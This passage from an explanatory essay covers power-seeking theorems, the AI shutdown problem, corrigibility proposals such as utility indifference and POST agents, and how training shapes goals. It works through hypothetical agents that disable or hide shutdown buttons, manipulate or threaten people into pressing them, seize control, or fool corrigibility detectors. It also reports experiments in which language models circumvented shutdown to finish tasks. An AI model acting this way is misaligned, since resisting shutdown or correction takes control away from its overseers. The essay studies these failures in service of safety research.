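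Death leads to one final state, and survival can lead to 16, one for each pattern of pixels. For any reward function over states, at least 16/17 of the reshuffled versions therefore favour survival. (Strictly, an agent that must flip exactly one pixel at every step can finish with only eight of the 16 patterns, which would make the fraction 8/9. All 16 are possible if the agent can also leave the screen alone.)

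Goals with a single target state give the same count. Suppose one of the 17 final states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The agent maximises its average reward by reaching the state with the 1. Moving the 1 to each state in turn gives 17 possible goals, and the agent has to survive to achieve 16 of them. An agent that doesn't add up rewards can therefore still have this tendency, if its goal is about where it ends up and most of the possible final states require survival.

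The two kinds of goal give different counts when several final states are acceptable. If we draw a target set of a given size at random, the chances are:

| Acceptable final states, out of 17 | Agent must survive | Either will do | Agent must die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 8 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 16 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

An agent whose reward function gives every state a different value is never indifferent between death and survival, while an agent with a large target set often is. When at least two final states are acceptable, the agent never has to die to reach its goal, so the tendency to favor survival doesn't reverse, but most of the largest target sets give the agent no reason to resist death.

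### What the utility function depends on

Turner used the same screen to compare utility functions over different things. For each one, the number of outcomes available after death and after survival determines how strong the tendency is:

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Reshuffled versions that favour survival | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or more than 10²⁹ | at least 10²⁹/(10²⁹ + 1) | strong |
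| Average reward over states | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 | moderate |
| The whole sequence of actions and screens | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | half, apart from ties | none |

The tendency is much stronger for sequences of screens than for average reward because there are far more sequences than final screens. On a 100-by-100-pixel screen, survival makes 10¹⁹⁶ sequences possible.

The result is less intuitive when utility depends on the actions themselves. Each sequence of actions is then a separate outcome. In this example, a dead agent can go on choosing actions, even though they no longer change the screen, so there are as many possible sequences after death as after survival. Turner notes that the optimal behaviour for a random utility function of this kind would look like random twitching.

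This result depends on how we model death. A real shutdown stops the agent from acting, so only one sequence of actions and screens could follow it, and survival would have the same advantage as in the first row. The first row's result depends just as much on what the screens show. If each screen also showed the agent's latest choice, a sequence of screens would contain all its actions, and the tendency to survive would disappear. To apply the comparison to a real system, we'd have to know what the system can still do and observe after its operator intervenes.

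The table also doesn't show that designers should avoid goals about histories, because its first row covers every way of assigning values to 10²⁹ sequences. Nobody could write down more than a tiny fraction of these functions, and practical reward functions usually depend on a few features of a state. In one of Turner's later examples, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. A well-trained agent gathers as much as it can of any resource with a positive weight, but throws its resources away if all the weights are negative.

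The agent in this example seeks more of a resource because having more increases its reward, and we don't need to count reward functions to explain this. If the goal were instead to finish with exactly 100 units of ore, the agent would have a reason to gather ore until it had 100 and a reason not to gather more.

### Does rationality alone make an agent seek power?

The lack of any tendency in the last row is relevant to an older dispute about *coherence arguments*, which start from the losses an agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses them to explain why we would expect a sufficiently advanced AI to reason using probabilities and expected utility.

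Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If they start with a slice of pineapple, they will pay a penny to swap it for onion, then swap the onion for mushroom and the mushroom for pineapple. They end up with the same kind of slice and a penny less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. According to the argument, an agent that avoids all such losses must behave as though it were maximising expected utility.

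Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, his reason is that even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function. The pizza eater could value the sequence of swaps itself, in which case the penny buys what they want. Turner's comparison supports Shah's point, because an agent with a utility function over its own actions can be coherent and have no tendency to stay alive.

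Yudkowsky answered that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. In almost any reinforcement learning environment, an agent's reward depends on later outcomes, so training penalises strategies that go round in circles, even though someone could in principle prefer them.

This answer adds a premise about training. One commenter argued that we first need a reason to think an AI will care about outcomes, and only then can we argue that a highly capable AI that cares about outcomes will seek power. The commenter gave the example of a pretend stock market for high-school students who don't care about making lots of fake money and would rather make the prices match their favourite funny numbers. The coherence theorem would fail in this classroom because nobody would take the many easy profits available.

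Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. That is a good reason to expect consistency in a market, but it depends on the market rewarding people who make money. We also can't infer from it what the remaining traders plan to do with their winnings. AI Impacts nevertheless argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. The strength of any such force on an AI would depend on how people train and select that AI.

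### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to optimal policies, which learning algorithms rarely find in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property, *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes some setting, such as a utility function, and assigns each outcome a probability. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some way of reshuffling the setting makes B more likely than A whenever A was more likely before.

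They prove that a retargetable procedure favours B at least as often as A among the reshuffled settings. If there are n suitable ways of reshuffling, and no two lead to the same setting, it favours B at least n times as often as A. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that maximises utility and an agent that picks an ending at random are both retargetable from death to survival, but an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its utility function is not.

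Suppose instead that the player is a satisficer, which accepts any ending worth at least 5 and chooses at random between acceptable endings. If death is worth 10 or 5, it dies half the time, and if death is worth 0, it never does. Averaged over the six cases in the table, it survives two thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser.

If the satisficer considers the ghost first and accepts death whenever that outcome is good enough, it dies in four of the six cases, so it is not retargetable towards survival. Lowering an agent's standard therefore doesn't reduce its tendency to survive unless the agent also has a rule that favours shutdown, or doing nothing, among the acceptable options.

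An agent also needs some skill before a change in its reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has a key in the first room and a sword further on. Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. If a capable agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. But DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room under any such reward, so swapping the rewards doesn't change its behaviour.

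Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. Their analysis of the game is only semi-formal, and they note that the conclusion doesn't apply to systems that are retargetable over actions instead of outcomes.

Rewards for actions can even produce a tendency against survival. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder on its first move. If its reward depends on where it ends up, most ways of reshuffling the reward values among the outcomes lead it to climb down and live. But if its reward depends on which of the five possible moves it makes first, most reshufflings lead it to choose one of the other four and die.

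### From useful power to catastrophic power

In 2023 Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post explaining the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main objection was that the post gave an unrealistic picture of reward. In practice, rewards mostly update a network during training, and they need not become its goals. Turner has also written that we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the utility functions an agent may use internally when it plans. The theorems could therefore still apply to an agent that plans this way, but to use them we'd need to know about its actual goals.

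Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reshuffled sets of values, because some of them may be values the agent could not easily have had. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would favour robbery, but this doesn't mean that the person only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of reshufflings that favour a crime, without making the person much more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

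Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can't leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reshuffled reward functions favour going there. Similarly, in the pixel example, a dead agent could be allowed to choose one of 100 captions for its frozen screen. There would then be 100 final states after death and 16 after survival, so only about 14 per cent of single-target goals would require the agent to survive.

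If that result is a good guide to behaviour, we can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If agents would instead realise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, we can predict little about their behaviour from the number of states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which seems right. On this view, fractions such as 16/17 are not probabilities that a real agent will resist shutdown. But arguments about agents with known goals are unaffected. The tank robot would still avoid Dreamland while its tank was empty, because counting sheep there wouldn't fill the tank.

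There is also a large gap between finding power useful and taking over the world. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

| Claim | What it would take to be true |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would help with a wide range of goals |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded |

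Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may give up a great deal of power for the sake of one of them. The theorems don't show that agents will seek power at others' expense. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources this way, and an agent could seek power in their sense in order to save the whales.

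Tarsney defends a more modest thesis that doesn't rely on MDPs or sums of rewards. In this model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and has a utility function over the final outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if from there it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, and at least one more. If we know only that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and have no reason to expect it to favour any particular one, it is more likely to choose the position with more power. Survival usually gives an agent more power than death, assuming a living agent could produce the same result as its own death by doing nothing.

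Few real choices are this simple, since each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices without more information about agents' goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the others. The chances of success are:

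| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the only good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Avoid the only bad outcome | 1 | 0.92 |

If there are ten possible outcomes, one target-state goal might accept only one of them and another might accept nine. An agent with the first goal does better by making the accepted outcome more likely, while an agent with the second does better by ruling out the one it does not accept. Knowing that an agent has a target-state goal is therefore not enough to tell which kind of power it will seek.

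One agent's power also need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would have reason to seek such power, unless they already expected a very good outcome without it or trying to gain it would greatly set back their goals. How much these exceptions matter varies greatly with the agent's goal.

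Suppose a robot's goal is to fill one tank, and it has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so by ordinary means. Taking control of the world could raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the robot would not attempt it if the attempt carried a 1 per cent risk of leaving the tank empty. Another robot's goal is to fill as many tanks as possible. It expects to fill one by ordinary means and a million if it controls the world. Even if failure would leave it with no full tanks, it would try to take control if the chance of success were greater than one in a million.

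Giving the second robot some concern for people might not be enough to stop it. If the value of more tanks has no upper limit, enough of them would outweigh any fixed penalty for disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment *rapid swamping*, and doubts that existing arguments show people will build and deploy such agents. In support, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The response was that it would not infect people with tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence that a model can understand the limits people leave unstated in a goal, but weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had the power to act.

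## Accepting shutdown and correction

People often want to switch a machine off because it is doing the wrong thing, so they usually need to do it before the machine has finished. A robot that only has to fill the tank once has the most to lose from shutdown at that point, because it fails its goal if it is switched off while the tank is empty. Once the tank is full, shutdown no longer affects the goal.

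For the reward-sum robot with a full tank and γ = 0.9, the loss depends on whether rewards continue after shutdown. If they do, let W be the value of a full tank with the robot off. The tank stays full through the next step with probability 0.9, so

W = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × W),

which gives W = 0.9/0.19, the 4.74 mentioned earlier. If the designer instead counts reward only while the robot is running, shutdown lowers its expected return from 10 to 0.

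These losses determine how much work the robot would give up to stay on. Suppose it can disable its switch by neglecting the tank for n steps, during which it earns nothing, and then carry on with a full tank. Disabling the switch is then worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. If rewards continue after shutdown, the robot would neglect the tank for up to seven steps. If they stop at shutdown, it would do so for any number of steps, because a delayed reward is still worth more than nothing.

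An achievement goal makes shutdown harmless only after the robot has done what its program specifies. If the program specifies the wrong tank, the owner will want to step in before the robot finishes, when shutdown would still prevent it from achieving its goal. Even after finishing, the robot may doubt that it has succeeded, like the broom with its cauldron, which gives it a small reason to stay on.

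### Conditions for a corrigible agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether an agent could have no such reasons. They define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault. When it changes itself or builds new systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

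They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
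5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple proposal adds penalties for manipulation to the agent's normal goal. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to seek ways to influence people that the programmers' definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail.

Another idea is to switch between two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down after someone presses the button. This makes the agent shut down, but it may also give the agent a stake in whether anyone presses the button. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. By interfering, the agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but its work is then worth only 9. Its expected utility is:

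| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent prevents shutdown if it is worth too little and seeks it if it is worth too much. An agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows towards 10 as interference takes away less of the agent's reward. A designer would also have to keep adjusting the value of shutdown, because if luck made normal work worth 20, the agent would have a reason to resist.

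### Indifference and its side effects

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI might respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it has no reason to do either.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets a correction f(a) if someone presses the button after it takes action a:

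f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

The first term makes up for the work the agent can no longer do, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction doesn't depend on what it does afterward.

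Unfortunately, it also won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose the tank robot can install a new pump controller that is slightly more efficient but ignores the shutdown button:

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility if someone does | 1 | 0 |
| Correction | 9 | 10.01 |
| Total if someone presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |

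The robot installs the new controller even though it makes shutdown fail, because the correction more than makes up for the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever will. In a talk published by MIRI, Soares says such a system would readily approve an update that deletes all references to the button as dead code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires that the AI want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

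Acting on this false certainty can also give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the agent's expected utility would rise to 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

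They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove this incentive, but saw the failure to preserve the button as harder to fix, because compensation is central to the method. It is also unclear how much an agent should give up to preserve its button. If it had to preserve the button no matter what, it might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

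*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method that also removes the gain from resisting. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, and these predictions are used to set its reward. The paper calls a goal corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates. This standard seems weaker than that of Soares and colleagues, since an agent might meet it and still have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

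### Remaining in control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that preferences purely about the distant future are the wrong kind for making an AI accept shutdown and correction. He compares two goals, "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could achieve the second by taking all power away from people now and giving it back much later. This plan fails the first goal, which requires people to stay in control throughout.

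He proposes an AI that makes paperclips but gives each possible plan two scores. One score measures how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", and the other measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI would learn both concepts, much as people learn what "going to the football game" means, and would choose a plan that scores well on both. A plan to remove its own off-switch would score very low on human control. Unlike an indifferent agent, the AI therefore has a reason to preserve the switch.

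But basing utility on histories is not enough by itself. Soares and colleagues had already defined utility over whole histories, and their agent still did not meet all five conditions. Turner's screen example suggests that most ways of valuing whole sequences of states favour survival even more strongly than goals about the final state. Byrnes needs one particular preference about histories, and the hard part is specifying it.

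Some natural candidates give an AI a reason to manipulate people. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which someone presses the switch and the AI shuts down to histories in which someone presses the switch and the AI stays on. It can avoid the second kind by making sure that nobody presses the switch, and it has an even stronger reason to do this if it ranks histories without a press highest. Another commenter argued that such preferences only require the press and the shutdown to occur together, while people want the press to *cause* the shutdown. Whether the press would cause it depends on what would happen if someone pressed the switch, which the actual history may not show.

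States can also contain records of the past. If a logbook recorded every event, an AI could care about the whole history by caring only about what the logbook will contain in 2050. Byrnes replies that if the AI can alter the logbook, it will do that instead of making the events happen. He thinks that if the logbook is perfect and nobody can alter it, it is more helpful to say that the AI has preferences about histories and that the logbook is a detail of how the AI works.

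Other commenters doubted that an AI could learn the concept of human control well enough. If training rewards plans that a detector classifies as corrigible, the AI may learn to fool the detector. Byrnes answers with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She isn't trying to fool a rainforest detector in her head, and she would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had succeeded. But she and a colleague might still disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the rainforest. Byrnes regards such unusual cases as an important open problem.

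The proposal also has no mathematical statement. When he was asked for one, at least for a toy world, he replied that nobody knows how to formalise concepts like "the humans remain in control", although people use such concepts all the time. Without a mathematical statement, it is hard to tell how much protection the second score would give. Suppose the AI averages its two scores. A plan that scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for human control averages 0.8, while a plan that scores 1 for paperclips and 0.7 for control averages 0.85, so the AI would choose the second plan and take some control away from people. The proposal is a good reply to the claim that no capable agent could care about what happens along the way, but nobody can test it as a design yet.

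### Three theorems about the button

Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gets similar results from weaker assumptions. In his setting, the agent can *prevent* a press, *cause* one or *leave* the button alone. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. He assumes:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Which of two options the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is available |
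| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
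| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B |

The *First Theorem* states that an agent that meets these conditions will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, and will reliably cause one if it prefers what follows a press. Each action gives some chance of either outcome, and the agent chooses the action most likely to lead to the one it prefers. The reward-sum tank robot with a full tank would therefore prevent a press if it met the conditions. A robot that is certain it has achieved its only goal has no preference either way, so the theorem does not apply to it.

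An agent could avoid this result by rarely having a preference between shutting down and continuing. The *Second Theorem* shows why this is difficult for a useful agent. Suppose an agent can have a short or a long run, and discovers between zero and five facts in either. Among runs of equal length, it prefers those with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, at least 30 involve a preference.

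The theorem assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. It also restricts an agent less if the agent makes few distinctions. If an agent with an achievement goal doesn't care how quickly it succeeds, all successful runs are equally good to it, whatever their length. It then gains nothing by prolonging a run that has already succeeded, though it still has a reason to prolong one that hasn't.

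In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and effort, which might deter the agent. According to the *Third Theorem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it would give up to prevent shutdown. Thornley shows that if the fact-finding agent prefers 101 facts at step two to 50 facts at step one, it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step two. The tank robot that keeps earning after shutdown would neglect its work for seven steps to stay on at γ = 0.9, but for 248 steps at γ = 0.99. Designers could make agents less patient, but this would also make them worse at long tasks.

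Training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would violate the third condition in the table. Thornley doubts that designers could rely on such training. An agent that has learned not to block someone's way to the button may still mislead the person, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Designers could train against each of these in turn, but they wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interference. Even if it had, the aversion might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

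### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem leaves out an important event, a person asking the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, yet drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks.

An agent may have reason to accept shutdown because the request can give it information about the risks of continuing. Suppose the tank robot, for which continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4.74, also wants to avoid a flood, which would reduce its total by 100. It should stop if the request convinces it that continuing carries more than about a 5.3 per cent risk of a flood. An agent could also care about respecting people's wishes for their own sake. It would then rank a history in which it stops when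 asked above one in which it resists.

Both reasons depend on the agent's goal. The robot treats the request as a warning only because its goal already counts floods as bad. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that drugs people because it aims to maximise their inner satisfaction. It may learn from their complaints whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it will still resist being switched off, because then it couldn't go on drugging them. Such an agent can learn from people how to achieve its goal better, but what it learns doesn't correct the goal.

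Thorstad's conclusion applies only to arguments about existential catastrophe. Those arguments depend on the assumption that agents would cause a catastrophe and also ignore an emphatic request to stop. This is much stronger than assuming that agents won't always do what people want. Thornley's worry about unreliable training gives some reason to take the possibility of such agents seriously, but his theorems don't show how likely it is.

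Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 also support a mixed view. According to Thorstad, researchers found that some leading models got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown usually made this much less common, and clearer instructions eliminated it in a follow-up test of several models. The results suggest that models can resist shutdown when they have an unfinished task and conflicting instructions, but they are weaker evidence of a general aim to survive.

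### Ignoring how long the run will last

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST, where length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, but has no preference between either of them and a short run with three. It can't consider all three equally good, since it prefers one long run to the other. Improving the long run or the short run never creates a preference between them, so the reasoning behind the Second Theorem doesn't apply.

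Suppose a robot fills tanks and expects the operator to switch it off after one or two days. Disabling the switch would take as long as filling one tank.

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks filled if shutdown comes after one day | 5 | 4 |
| Tanks filled if shutdown comes after two days | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of shutdown after one day | 90% | 10% |
| Expected number of tanks | 5.5 | 8.5 |

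An ordinary maximiser disables the switch because this makes a second day more likely. The POST agent compares 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, and leaves the switch alone in both cases. It ignores the change in the chance of shutdown, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. This step also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them.

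The protection applies only when a robot resists shutdown in order to run longer. Suppose disabling the switch also gave the robot access to more water, so it could fill 12 tanks by the end of the second day. Its choice would then depend on how much weight it gave each run length. With equal weights, disabling the switch would score 8 and leaving it alone 7.5. A robot could also block its switch by accident, for example by building a new tank on top of it.

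*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes how designers might train a POST agent. The agent plays a series of short episodes that look the same to it, and earns rewards for useful work. It earns less if it keeps choosing episodes of the same length, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is therefore to choose the length at random and work well whatever the length.

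Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. They measured the agents' neutrality by

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

With two possible run lengths, this score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score compares the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents came close to the best possible result on both scores.

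Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness omits a large loss. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A standard agent presses it and collects both available coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for it whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

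This indifference keeps the agent from resisting shutdown, so designers can't remove the loss entirely. They can limit it by letting people decide how long the agent runs, since a POST agent still works well during a long run. But the definition of shutdown then matters a lot, because if running out of battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to spend time recharging.

### Being off as the target state

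In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a quite different target-state goal. Their AI would have only one final goal, to be shut down. To get useful work from it, people would put obstacles between it and shutdown, then remove them once it had completed its tasks. For example, they could keep its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI developed dangerous hacking abilities, it would use them to open the safe and switch itself off.

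Shutdown has an advantage as a target over ten paperclips or a full cauldron, because an AI that has reached it can't keep checking whether it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that the AI can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, because if it is thinking, it must still exist. It could take extreme measures only before shutdown, which it might do if it expected no second chance after a failed attempt. But they argue that simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable than first trying to overpower people.

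Even so, the AI's behaviour depends on the details of the target. If the AI expects people to switch it back on and wants to avoid permanent shutdown, it may set up defences before it switches itself off. If it regards all its copies as parts of itself, it may try to destroy them too.

The main difficulty, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that an agent that values shutdown too highly may frighten or annoy people into pressing the shutdown button because that is quicker than doing its work. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 when it shuts down, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it finishes its work, people will switch it off on the tenth step, for a discounted reward of about 0.39. If it threatens to flood the workshop, they will switch it off on the second step, and the discounted reward rises to 0.9.

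Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. People could cut the AI's computing power until it can no longer do harm, but delay the complete shutdown it is trying to reach. If the delay lasted until the twentieth step, threatening people would be worth only about 0.14 to the AI, and it would do better to work. This works only if people would carry out the slow shutdown even while the AI was threatening them, and the AI expects them to. Goldstein and Robinson accept that early versions may misbehave, but think people could learn from each failure because the AI would end up shut down.

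They think a reward for shutting down would be easier to specify than the exact balance that utility indifference requires. But an indifferent agent generally has no reason to provoke people into pressing its button, except in cases like the coin. A shutdown-seeking AI may also fail to be corrigible in the wider sense. If people tried to give it a more useful goal, it would have a reason to resist, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

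## What kind of goal a trained system ends up with

The agents discussed so far have whatever goals their designers wrote down. Developers can't give a neural network a goal this way. Instead, they choose a reward and use it to adjust the network's behavior through training. The trained network may pursue a state of the world, something that usually accompanied the reward during training, or the reward itself. It may also have no aim that we could usefully call a goal.

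### How reward changes a policy

*Policy gradient* methods, a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, start with a network that gives each action a in state s a probability π(a | s). After the agent acts, a simple version of the algorithm changes the network's parameters by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the return that followed, α is a small step size, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The training program needs to know R, but the network may never receive it as an input or represent it in any way. When training ends, the program stops calculating R and the network goes on acting.

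Two policies that act alike in training earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration, using a video game in which an agent got a reward for collecting a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent is still skilful in a new situation but uses its skill for something its designers did not intend.

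A similar agent learned to look for cheese in small mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. *What goals will AIs have?*, a forecasting post about future AI systems, lists three rules that would have worked equally well in those mazes:

- get the cheese
- go to the top right corner, and once there, get the cheese
- get the cheese if it is in the top right corner, and otherwise avoid it

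Tests with the cheese in other places showed that the network had learned something like the second rule. The post attributes this to some concepts being easier than others for a network to learn as goals, though it says that predicting which ones relies more on judgment than on systematic methods.

The coin agent could have had a target state, such as being at the end of the level, or only a habit of moving right. Moving the coin isn't enough to tell which, because we'd also have to move the end of the level.

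### Is reward the optimisation target?

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents produced by deep reinforcement learning, meaning that such agents won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argued that we shouldn't read a reward function as a measure of how good different outcomes are, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

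Turner gives the example of an AI that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. If the AI later learns that pressing a certain button triggers the reward, training has not yet strengthened any computations about pressing it. The AI may even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

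Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return, so one objection is that the agent must end up pressing the button if doing so has the highest return. Turner replies that these proofs assume the agent explores far more than any real agent could. The tank robot can try every action in every state many times, but a real-world robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

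*What goals will AIs have?* says the main argument for expecting AIs to seek reward is that training selects for it. If an AI aims at anything else, it will score lower in some training situations than an AI that aims at reward, and training will correct the difference. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward only when it reaches the one red object in a maze, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet few people make that their aim.

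This answer works as long as the reward and the red object occur together. The objection is about cases where one occurs without the other, so its strength depends on how common those cases are in training. If the reward and the intended task conflict in one episode in a million, training may end before the conflicts have much effect. But if graders often make mistakes that a model can predict, the model has many chances to learn that pleasing the grader brings more reward than doing the task.

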